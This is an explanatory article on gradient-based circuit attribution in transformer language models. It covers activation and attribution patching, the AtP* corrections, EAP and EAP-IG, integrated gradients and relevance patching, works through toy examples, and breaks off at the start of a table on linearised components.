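# Gradient approximations in circuit attribution for language models

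## What circuit attribution measures and why it uses gradients

Circuit attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by its internal computations. A researcher picks a behaviour narrow enough to measure, such as a language model's choice between "is" and "are" after a given subject, and scores each of the model's internal components by how much it contributes to the behaviour. The components with the largest scores and the connections between them form a circuit, a small part of the model that researchers claim carries out the behaviour.

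The direct way to score a component is to change its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given prompt), run the model again and measure how much the output changes. This takes one run per component, and large models can have billions of components. Most methods therefore use gradients, the same kind of derivative that training uses, to estimate the effect of the change, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every component.

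### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits. A softmax, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each by the total, turns them into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer adds two vectors to it, one from an attention block and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, layer $i$ computes

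$$\mathbf r^{(i)}=\mathbf r^{(i-1)}+\mathbf a^{(i)}+\mathbf m^{(i)},$$

where $\mathbf a$ is the attention output and $\mathbf m$ the MLP output. The final residual stream is therefore a plain sum with one term per block, which is what makes it sensible to ask how much each term contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block consists of several heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. At position $t$ the head takes the dot product of its query with the keys at all positions up to $t$, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

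$$\text{head}_t=W_O\sum_{s\le t}A_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad A_{ts}=\operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors and $W_O$ is a learned matrix. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and values determine what it is.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The intermediate numbers are the neurons. In many recent models, including Llama 3, the MLP is gated, meaning each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same input. Normalisation steps rescale the residual stream before each block and before the logits. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries.

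Errors in a gradient score come from the network's nonlinear steps, which are the attention softmax and the weighted sum that uses its output, the MLP's activation functions and products, and the division inside normalisation. The remaining steps are addition and matrix multiplication, which a gradient describes exactly.

Researchers choose whether a component is a whole layer, a head, a neuron, or an edge, which is the connection from one component's output to another's input. Some use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus an error term. These directions are called features.

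### Two test tasks

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to trace a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In subject-verb agreement, the model must produce a verb that matches its subject in number, often with another noun in between. As of late 2026, researchers still use both tasks regularly.

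| Task | Clean prompt | Counterfactual prompt | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | The key on the cabinet | logit of "are" minus logit of "is" |

The clean prompt is the one under study, and the counterfactual prompt differs from it in one key detail. The metric, a logit difference, reduces the output to a single number. On IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

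Attribution scores describe the difference between two prompts, so they depend on the choice of counterfactual. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several counterfactuals for IOI. Exchanging the roles of the two names, as in the table, picks out the components that represent which name is the indirect object and where it stands. Putting a third name in the last clause picks out the components that register a repeated name. A component with the same activation on both prompts gets a score of zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. With the pair in the table, for example, the components that mark the next word as a name score zero. Readers can easily mistake the scores for a description of the whole task, which would leave these components out.

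### Activation patching

Activation patching is the intervention that the gradient methods try to imitate. The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value. Everything downstream of that component recomputes. For a component $n$, a clean prompt $x$, a counterfactual prompt $x'$ and a metric $m$, the effect is

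$$I(n)=m\big(x\mid \mathrm{do}(n\leftarrow n(x'))\big)-m(x).$$

The "do" marks an intervention that sets $n$ directly, regardless of its inputs. A strongly negative value means the clean activation was supporting the behaviour.

Activation patching can also insert clean activations into the counterfactual run. The two directions can give different results even when both are computed exactly. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that fires if either A or B does. Corrupting A alone changes nothing because B still holds its clean value, and the same is true of corrupting B alone. Patching into the clean run therefore misses both, while patching clean values into the counterfactual run finds them. If C needs both A and B, only patching into the clean run finds them. Even a perfect estimate of activation patching can therefore miss redundant components.

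Activation patching takes too much compute to be a general screening tool. With $k$ components and $n$ prompts, it needs on the order of $nk$ forward passes, compared with $n$ for the gradient method (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). GPT-2 small already has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLPs, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, treating the same neuron at two positions as two components, and each component would need its own run.

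### Attribution patching as a first-order estimate

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed to replace all of these runs with a linear approximation. Write $a$ for a component's clean activation, $a'$ for its counterfactual activation and $\delta=a'-a$ for the change. With the prompt and the rest of the computation fixed, the metric is a function $m(a)$ of this one activation, and a Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

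$$m(a+\delta)-m(a)=\nabla_a m\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\dots$$

The left side is the activation patching effect. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient itself changes along the way. Dropping everything after the first term leaves the attribution patching score:

$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean run}}.$$

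One forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations, and one backward pass from the metric supplies the gradients, since backpropagation computes the derivative for every intermediate activation on its way to the input. After that each component costs a subtraction and a dot product. Nanda worked out the saving for every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. That comes to 120,000 patches, against three passes that together cost about as much as four forward passes, so the speed-up is roughly 30,000-fold. (Nanda's own version inserts clean activations into the counterfactual run and takes the gradient there; the formula above is the now more common mirror image.)

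A toy network shows how the estimate behaves. Head A adds a single number $a$ to the residual stream. A later neuron B squares this number and outputs $b=a^2$, much as a gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input. The metric is $m=a+b$. On the clean prompt, $a=2$, so $b=4$ and $m=6$. On the counterfactual prompt, $a'=0$.

Activation patching sets $a$ to 0, B recomputes to 0, and the metric falls from 6 to 0, so the effect is −6. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at the clean run, $1+2a=5$, by the change in $a$, −2, to get −10. This estimate has the right sign but is too large in magnitude by 4, because it omits the second-order term $\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot(-2)^2=4$. If the counterfactual activation were 1 instead of 0, the true effect would be −4 and the estimate −5. Halving the change cuts the error to a quarter, which is why the method does better on small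 activations, such as the output of one head, than on an entire residual stream. At the counterfactual run, where $a=0$, the gradient through B is zero, so the estimated effect of restoring $a$ to 2 is +2, while the true effect is +6.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the same formula to edges. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at another component's input, and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. Hanna and colleagues then combined EAP with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and called the result EAP-IG. In the toy network, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 3, and multiplying it by −2 gives the correct answer of −6.

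Syed and colleagues also point out that attribution patching fails with KL divergence, which some researchers use to measure the effect of a patch. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the clean one. On the clean run it is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero, and attribution patching returns zero for every component.

Few people who use these scores treat them as final. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter, then actually patch the top candidates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes its gradient scores as a way to generate hypotheses. False negatives are worse than false positives in this workflow, because nobody goes back to check a component that scored near zero.

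### Direct and total effect

A component can influence the output in two ways: its own output can push the right logit up, or later components can use what it computed. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this distinction to language models from causal statistics. In the definitions that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give, the total effect lets the change spread through the whole network, while the direct effect holds the other variables at their clean values. With $n'$ for the counterfactual activation and $R$ for the other components,

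$$\mathrm{TE}(n)=m\big(x\mid\mathrm{do}(n=n')\big)-m(x),$$
$$\mathrm{DE}(n)=m\big(x\mid\mathrm{do}(n=n',\,R=R(x))\big)-m(x).$$

Ordinary activation patching measures the total effect. In the toy network, head A has a total effect of −6 but a direct effect of −2, since the metric only falls from 6 to 4 when B is held at 4. Neuron B comes last and affects the output only directly, so both of its effects are −4. The direct effects add up to −6, the full change in the metric, while the total effects add up to −10 because they count the route from A through B twice. A ranking by total effect is still meaningful, but the scores are not shares of the output.

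Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components $R$ contains. McGrath and colleagues hold everything else fixed. Wang and colleagues, who scored only attention heads, let the change pass through MLPs and still called the effect direct. With everything else fixed, a neuron at the word "keys" has no direct effect on the verb's logit, because its influence must travel through attention to reach the position where the model predicts the verb. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "indirect effect" for the quantity defined above as the total effect.

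McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, even though the total effect includes more routes. When they ablated an attention layer (replaced its output with activations from other prompts), later layers changed their outputs in ways that compensated for the loss. In the middle layers, this restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

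### Faithfulness and completeness

Scores rank components one at a time. To judge the circuit as a whole, researchers ablate many components at once, usually by setting each to its average activation over a dataset. Let $m(C)$ be the average metric when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, $m(M)$ the metric of the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ the metric with everything ablated. Then

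$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}(C)=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the fully ablated model has one of 0.5. A circuit that reaches 2.9 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.8. If the model without the circuit still reaches 1.1, completeness is 0.2. Ideal faithfulness is 1 and ideal completeness is 0, so lower completeness is better. Reporting both helps detect redundancy, because a circuit can do the whole task alone while a second mechanism outside it does the task too, and only completeness will show the second mechanism.

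Both numbers can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely, and a circuit that leaves out such heads can score above 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an EAP circuit for IOI with a faithfulness of −0.12 on the same prompt template used to find it, which means the circuit performs worse than ablating everything.

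Definitions also vary enough between papers to make raw comparisons unsafe. Hanna and colleagues replace activations outside the circuit with counterfactual activations instead of averages, and use the model's score on the counterfactual prompt as $m(\varnothing)$. If that prompt reverses the model's preference from +3.5 to −3.5, a circuit that leaves the model undecided between "is" and "are" gets a faithfulness of 0.5. With averages, an undecided model often scores 0. Wang and colleagues' original completeness test was much harder to pass because it required the circuit and model to stay close after any subset of the circuit was removed. Their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference but failed this test on subsets found by a greedy search.

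Good component scores do not guarantee a faithful circuit. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) acknowledge that this applies to their own corrected scores, which estimate the effect of changing one component, whereas a faithfulness test changes thousands together.

### Three questions to ask of a gradient score

How well the gradient estimates an intervention's effect varies a good deal, and one can check it for any single component by running the patch. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues compared attribution scores with exact patching across edges and found a fairly weak relation ($R^2 = 0.27$). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the second-order term in the expansion above, and in particular to nonlinear steps downstream of the patched component.

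Many recent methods take the gradient through a replacement model instead of the original network. The replacement is either a copy of the network with its nonlinear factors held fixed, as in *RelP* (2025), or a version in which trained sparse components replace the MLP layers. A gradient can describe the replacement model perfectly and still be wrong about how the original responds to a change. Agreement between scores and interventions inside the replacement model is no evidence that the scores are right about the original, which is why Arora and colleagues run their final tests on the original network.

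Repeating the analysis may not give the same circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG can find a significantly different circuit when given fresh prompts from the same distribution. The method's settings also matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a case in which changing both the rule for combining scores across prompts and the type of patching gave a circuit with almost no overlap with the median one. Better gradients might not help, because even exact activation patching has sampling error when the sample of prompts is small.

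## Errors of the original network's gradient, and corrections that keep the network

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the slope of the metric changes between the clean and the counterfactual activation. In the toy network of the previous section, the slope changed gradually, and an estimate of −10 for an effect of −6 would still have put head A near the top of a ranking. Attention can produce much larger errors, including scores near zero for components with large effects.

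### Saturation

Suppose a head can attend to two positions, with values 1 and 0. A softmax over two scores depends only on their difference $s$, and it puts a weight of $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ on the first position, which is also the head's output. On the clean run $s$ is 5, so the output is 0.993. The counterfactual query makes the two scores equal, which lowers the output to 0.5, a change of −0.493. The gradient approximation multiplies the slope of $\sigma$ at 5, which is 0.0066, by the change in $s$, −5. This gives −0.033, about a fifteenth of the true effect.

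The head has moved half of its attention elsewhere, yet the gradient score is close to zero because the clean run is on a flat part of the curve. Researchers call this saturation. It can also happen with more than two positions, because if all other scores stay fixed, the weight on any one key is still a sigmoid of that key's score. The error affects queries, keys and every earlier component that acts through them. It does not affect values, since the head's output is linear in the values once the weights are fixed. Neurons can also saturate when their input is negative enough that the activation function is flat.

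Kramár and colleagues ranked attention components in the open model Pythia-12B by true effect and by attribution score, using a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in and a counterfactual prompt about Beijing. Many of the components that ranked much lower by attribution score than by true effect were queries and keys that substantially changed an attention weight when patched.

In the other direction, the estimate is too large. At $s=0$ the slope is 0.25, so the estimated effect of restoring the difference of 5 is +1.25, while the true effect is +0.493. Patching the top candidates will expose such overestimates.

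### The 2023 comparison with activation patching

Syed and colleagues measured the size of such errors in a real model by comparing EAP with exact patching on the docstring task. This comparison, which gave the $R^2$ of 0.27, also gave a line of best fit with a slope of 0.531. They concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The slope is weaker evidence of a general tendency to overestimate than it seems, because scatter alone could produce a slope of about one half. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. When two sets of scores have equal spread, the slope of the least-squares line equals their correlation, whichever set is on the horizontal axis.

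For the worst outlier, Syed and colleagues moved the edge's activation gradually from its clean to its counterfactual value and recorded the metric along the way. Corrupting this edge raised the logit difference slightly. The curve was concave, climbing quickly near the clean value and then flattening, so the tangent at the clean value overshot it. The curves for the other outliers they examined had the same shape. The docstring model has four attention layers and no MLPs, so neurons can't be the source of the curvature.

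EAP still did well at finding circuits, which is what it was built to do. On two of three tasks, it was better at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand than ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time using activation patching. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the docstring result further. Evidently, scores that estimate patching effects poorly can still rank many of the right edges near the top, although the hand-found circuits used to judge which edges are right are imperfect.

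### Large changes under normalisation

Normalisation causes a different error, which grows with the size of the patch. Leaving out learned scales and a constant factor, RMSNorm maps a residual stream vector $\mathbf r$ to $\mathbf r/\|\mathbf r\|$. For a small change $\boldsymbol\delta$, the derivative gives

$$\frac{\boldsymbol\delta-(\boldsymbol\delta\cdot\hat{\mathbf r})\,\hat{\mathbf r}}{\|\mathbf r\|},\qquad \hat{\mathbf r}=\frac{\mathbf r}{\|\mathbf r\|}.$$

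The derivative drops the part of the change that lies along $\mathbf r$, because slightly lengthening or shortening a vector doesn't change its direction. This is correct for a small change but badly wrong for a large one. Suppose the clean vector is (1, 0), the counterfactual vector is (0, 1), and the metric is the first coordinate minus the second. Patching takes the metric from 1 to −1, an effect of −2. The change is (−1, 1), but the derivative keeps only (0, 1), so the estimate is −1, which includes the effect of adding the new content but not that of removing the old.

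Normalisation causes little error when a single head is patched, because the head's output is usually a small part of the residual stream and nearly at right angles to the rest. Patching the whole stream replaces everything at once. Nanda found that normalisation made attribution patching inaccurate on the residual stream even near the last layer, where he had expected it to work almost perfectly because the remaining computation is close to linear. In GPT-2 small, the estimates were also poor for the first MLP, but good for the other layer outputs and for heads. Marks and colleagues similarly found that the gradient was accurate for sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the effects.

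Nanda suggests treating the denominator as a constant in the backward pass, which gives exactly −2 in the example above. Kramár and colleagues analyzed the geometry for general vectors and found that a constant denominator helps when the two vectors have the same length, and nearly always when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees. It often makes the estimate worse when the vectors are close together, as they are for most patches of a single head or neuron.

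### Effects that cancel

A component can also get a score near zero even when no step of the computation is badly approximated. Suppose its direct effect on the metric is −2.0 and its effect through a later layer is +1.8, for a total of −0.2. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the other by 11%, giving +2.0, the component's score is about zero and it drops out of the ranking. The compensation between layers that McGrath and colleagues observed would create many such opposing effects.

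Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the three worst misses among Pythia-12B's neurons. They divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A large ratio means that other routes cancel most of the direct effect. The ratios for two of the three neurons were 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation can explain this miss only if indirect routes cancelled each other.

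Scores can also cancel across prompts if a component helps on some and hurts on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the scores, which discards their signs.

### The repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues propose AtP\*, which keeps the original network and the single-point gradient but changes how the gradient passes through the two places where errors arise.

The first repair recomputes the softmax. For a query at position $t$, it combines the counterfactual query with the clean keys, obtains the new attention weights $A'_{ts}$, and uses the gradient only from the weights onward:

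$$\hat I(q_t)=\sum_{s\le t}\big(A'_{ts}-A_{ts}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ts}}.$$

In the example with two positions, the weights change by −0.493 and +0.493 and their gradients are 1 and 0, so the score is −0.493, which is exact. The score still only approximates the effect of any nonlinearity after the head.

Keys take more work, because one key influences the weights at every later position. Recomputing each softmax separately for each of $T$ keys would take on the order of $T^3$ operations per head. A shortcut brings this down to $T^2$. When a single score changes by $\Delta_{ts}$, the new weight on that key is

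$$A'_{ts}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{A_{ts}}{1-A_{ts}}+\Delta_{ts}\right),$$

and all the other weights grow or shrink in the same proportion. Correcting every query and key in the model this way takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second repair, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. For each layer $\ell$ in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and computes all the scores again, which removes every route through the layer. With $\hat I_\ell(n)$ for the score that results and $L$ for the number of layers, the final score is

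$$\hat c(n)=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|.$$

The sum has $L$ terms but the divisor is $L-1$, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. If the component with estimated effects of −2.0 and +2.0 is in a 24-layer model, and its second route passes through a single later layer, then dropping that layer leaves a score of −2.0. Dropping any other layer gives zero, so the final score is 2/23, or about 0.09. GradDrop underestimates the true magnitude of 0.2, but the score is no longer zero, so a search might find the component. Because GradDrop takes absolute values, its scores don't distinguish components that support the behaviour from those that oppose it.

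In the Barcelona example, recomputing the softmax brought most of the improvement for attention components, and GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst missed neurons. GradDrop helps less over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt pair seldom cancel on the next. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They tested five settings on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On IOI, AtP\* did notably worse at estimating the effect of inserting clean activations into the counterfactual run, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

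For edges, they would keep the softmax correction but omit GradDrop, since opposing routes out of a component are already separate edges. For edges into neurons, they would take an approach similar to the one for queries, using the linear estimate up to the neuron's input, recomputing its activation function exactly, and then continuing with the gradient.

Patching the top-ranked components verifies their effects but not those of components ranked lower. To bound the effects this might miss, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of components, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. For every component, they compare the average effect of subsets with and without it. A t-test on the difference then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside, for example, the top 1,024. The test assumes that component effects roughly add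 up. Where components interact, the estimate is biased in proportion to the sampling probability, which is a reason to keep the subsets small.

### Integrated gradients in three forms

The other family of corrections uses integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in 2017 to score a network's inputs. The scores are guaranteed to add up to the difference between the network's output on the actual input and its output on a baseline input. Later researchers extended the method to components inside the network in at least three ways.

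Let $e$ and $e'$ be the token embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts. One cannot run a model on a word halfway between "keys" and "key", but one can run it on the blended embeddings $e_k=e'+\tfrac kK(e-e')$, for $k$ from 0 to $K$. Write $n_k$ for a component's activation on the blend $e_k$, so that $n_0=n'$ and $n_K=n$. With the sign convention used so far, in which a negative score means support for the behaviour, the three scores are

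$$\text{conductance:}\quad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(n_{k-1}-n_k\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{e_k}$$

$$\text{IG-inputs:}\quad\big(n'-n\big)\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{e_k}$$

$$\text{IG-activations:}\quad\big(n'-n\big)\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x,\;\mathrm{do}\left(n=n'+\frac kK(n-n')\right)}$$

Conductance and IG-inputs blend the embeddings, so every component in the network moves at once. IG-activations runs the model on the clean prompt $x$ and blends only the component's own activation. (Some printed versions, including the one in Marks and colleagues, omit the factor $1/K$. This leaves rankings alone but inflates the scores $K$-fold, which matters when one applies a fixed threshold or compares them with patched effects.)

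The methods also measure different quantities. IG-activations integrates the gradient along the path between the two activations that activation patching swaps, so with enough steps it gives the activation patching effect exactly. Conductance measures how much of the total change in the metric between the two prompts passes through the component. Its scores satisfy conservation, meaning that the scores in any layer that all the information must pass through add up to the full difference in the metric.

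Suppose the metric is the product of two components, each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching either one takes the metric from 1 to 0, so activation patching and IG-activations give −1 for both. Along the blended path, the metric's slope with respect to one component equals the value of the other, which averages one half. Conductance therefore gives each component −0.5, and the two scores sum to the full change of −1. Both results are valid, so a researcher who checks conductance scores against individual patches should expect disagreement even when the integral is computed exactly.

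IG-inputs, which Hanna and colleagues use in EAP-IG, guarantees neither property. Arora and colleagues call its path integral "misspecified". Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the distance the component moves in that step. IG-inputs instead averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the total distance, as though the component moved the same distance in every step.

The earlier toy network, with $m=a+a^2$, shows the difference between IG-inputs and conductance. Averaging the gradient gave the correct −6 there because head A's activation was assumed to rise evenly from 0 to 2 along the blend. If the activation instead follows $a=2\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the clean share of the blend, it spends more of the path at low values, where the gradient is small. The average gradient then falls from 3 to 7/3, and IG-inputs gives −4.67. Conductance still gives −6, because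 it puts more weight on the later part of the path, where the activation changes fastest. In general, the two results differ by the covariance along the path between the gradient and the activation's rate of change. The gap is likely to be large for a saturated attention head that switches abruptly somewhere between the prompts.

Arora and colleagues accept IG-inputs as a reasonable approximation to conductance when the steps are roughly even. Their objection to IG-inputs is mathematically sound, and using conductance instead would take little extra work, since it needs the same model runs and only requires storing each step's activations. It is less clear how much IG-inputs harms actual circuits, because their benchmark comparison does not include conductance.

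The table gives the passes each method needs for one prompt pair in a model with $L$ layers. $D$ is the number of blocks that the model computes one after another.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | one per component, plus the counterfactual run | 0 |
| Attribution patching, EAP | 2 | 1 |
| With recomputed softmax | 2, plus the equivalent of less than 2 | 1 |
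| AtP\* | as above | $L+1$ |
| IG-inputs, conductance | $K+1$ | $K$ |
| IG-activations | $KD+2$ | $KD$ |

IG-activations takes many backward passes because blending a component's value changes everything downstream, so only components in the same block can share a run. In a 12-layer model with separate attention and MLP blocks, ten steps take 240 backward passes. Blending a whole block at once also weakens the guarantee for individual scores. The scores add up to the effect of patching the block, but each is exact only if its component does not interact with the others in the block.

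### EAP-IG and its first results

Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG for cases where the clean gradient is zero even though the activation matters. It scores edges as EAP does, but replaces the clean gradient with the IG-inputs average. It then builds the circuit backwards from the logits, repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. Finally, it prunes components with no incoming edges. Unlike EAP, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because most of its gradients come from blended prompts.

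EAP-IG was compared with EAP and exact activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The gap in faithfulness between EAP-IG and EAP was widest on subject-verb agreement. EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges, and at 100 and 200 edges pruning removed every edge. EAP had missed one crucial edge, from the embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG scored highly. On naming the country for a given capital, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. On a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, the difference was about 0.1 for small circuits.

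On IOI, EAP-IG brought little improvement. Circuits from exact patching scores quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6. This happened only when the metric was the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, using 100 examples per task and no exact patching. In these models, EAP-IG did better wherever the two gradient methods differed visibly.

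The evidence is mixed on whether the improvement comes from better estimates of activation patching. EAP-IG's scores correlated with the patched effects above 0.8 on every task, always higher than EAP's, but its average error was smaller only by a tiny amount relative to the errors themselves. Over all edges, EAP's ranking was closer to that of exact patching. EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching only on roughly the top 50 edges, which decide whether a small circuit works. These results fit the mathematics above, since IG-inputs does not converge to the activation patching effect however many steps one takes.

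### How many steps

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG with 2 to 50 steps on three tasks. With two steps, it found unfaithful circuits for the year task and behaved much like EAP on IOI. With three or more steps, the circuits were about equally faithful, and the researchers chose five to leave a margin. Integrated gradients for inputs usually needs 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the integral. They suggest two reasons why EAP-IG needs fewer: faithful circuits may not require accurate integrals, and a clean prompt is much closer to its counterfactual than an image is to the black image often used as the baseline in computer vision.

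The two earlier examples show how the number of steps affects a single score. In both, the activation moves in equal steps between its clean and counterfactual values, and the average includes the clean endpoint but not the counterfactual one, as in EAP-IG.

| Gradients averaged | Squaring neuron (true effect −6) | Saturated softmax (true effect −0.493) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run only | −10 | −0.033 |
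| 2 steps | −8 | −0.192 |
| 5 steps | −6.8 | −0.371 |
| 10 steps | −6.4 | −0.432 |
| Clean and counterfactual runs | −6 | −0.642 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few steps. With five steps, the softmax score is still a quarter too small but no longer close to zero, which may be enough for a ranking.

The last row is a baseline from Hanna and colleagues that averages the gradients from the two unblended prompts, which takes two forward and two backward passes. It is exact whenever the metric is a quadratic function of the activation, because it cancels the second-order term, which Zhang and Wang identify as the source of most of attribution patching's error. In the experiments, EAP-IG beat this baseline only on subject-verb agreement. The slower IG-activations did about as well as EAP-IG across the six tasks. For a first pass over a new task, it is hard to do better than this baseline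 with the same amount of compute.

When the average uses only a few points, the choice of points matters. With one step, Hanna and colleagues' formula takes the gradient at the clean prompt, which makes it the same as EAP. Arora and colleagues note that in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a test suite for circuit-finding methods, one-step EAP-IG takes the gradient at the counterfactual prompt instead. In the squaring example, this changes the estimate from −10 to −2. Marks and colleagues, who use ten steps, also include the counterfactual endpoint and leave out the clean one.

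Using more gradients does not always give a better circuit. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues report that on Llama 3.1, plain EAP averages 0.08 over five tasks, EAP-IG with blended inputs 0.10, and EAP-IG with blended activations 0.16. All three are nearly perfect on IOI and arithmetic, but on the harder set of ARC, a collection of school science questions, they score 0.18, 0.22 and 0.37. EAP-IG's advantage in GPT-2 small therefore does not automatically carry over to a larger model and other tasks, and it is worth running plain EAP for comparison before committing to the extra passes.

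## Building a linearised copy of the network

Recomputing a softmax corrects one nonlinear step, and integrated gradients average over several runs. A third approach keeps the single backward pass of attribution patching but runs it through a simplified copy of the network. The copy has the original weights, but its nonlinear factors, such as the attention weights, stay fixed at their values on the given prompt. The backward pass then involves little besides addition and multiplication by constants. The copy is called a linearised model, and attribution patching through it is called relevance patching, or RelP. *RelP* introduced the name, and Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method at about the same time, adopted it.

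### The procedure

To compute RelP scores, a researcher

1. runs the model on the clean prompt, and also on the counterfactual prompt if the scores are to compare the two;
2. marks certain factors as constants during the clean run: the denominators in the normalisation steps, the attention weights, the nonlinear part of each activation function, and half of each product in a gated MLP;
3. takes one backward pass from the metric;
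4. multiplies each component's gradient by its activation, or by the change in its activation between the two prompts.

With the change in activation, the score is

$$\hat I_{\text{RelP}}(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean run}},$$

where $\tilde m$ is the metric as the linearised model computes it. This is the attribution patching formula with a different gradient, and it costs the same two forward passes and one backward pass.

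The marking in step 2 uses a stop-gradient, called `detach()` in PyTorch, which returns its input unchanged but makes the backward pass treat the result as a constant. Every activation and logit is therefore the same as in the original network, and only the gradients differ. The outputs would match whichever factors a researcher froze, so matching outputs are no evidence that a linearised model is a good one.

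The constants are also specific to the prompt. A different prompt produces different attention weights and denominators, so a RelP score averaged over 400 prompts is an average over 400 linearised models.

### The rule for each part

In the table, square brackets mark quantities that the backward pass treats as constants. A gated MLP computes two vectors, $u$ and $p$, from its input, and its neuron activations are $\operatorname{SiLU}(u)\odot p$. The activation function is $\operatorname{SiLU}(u) = u\,\sigma(u)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

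| Part | Original | Linearised |
|---|---|---|
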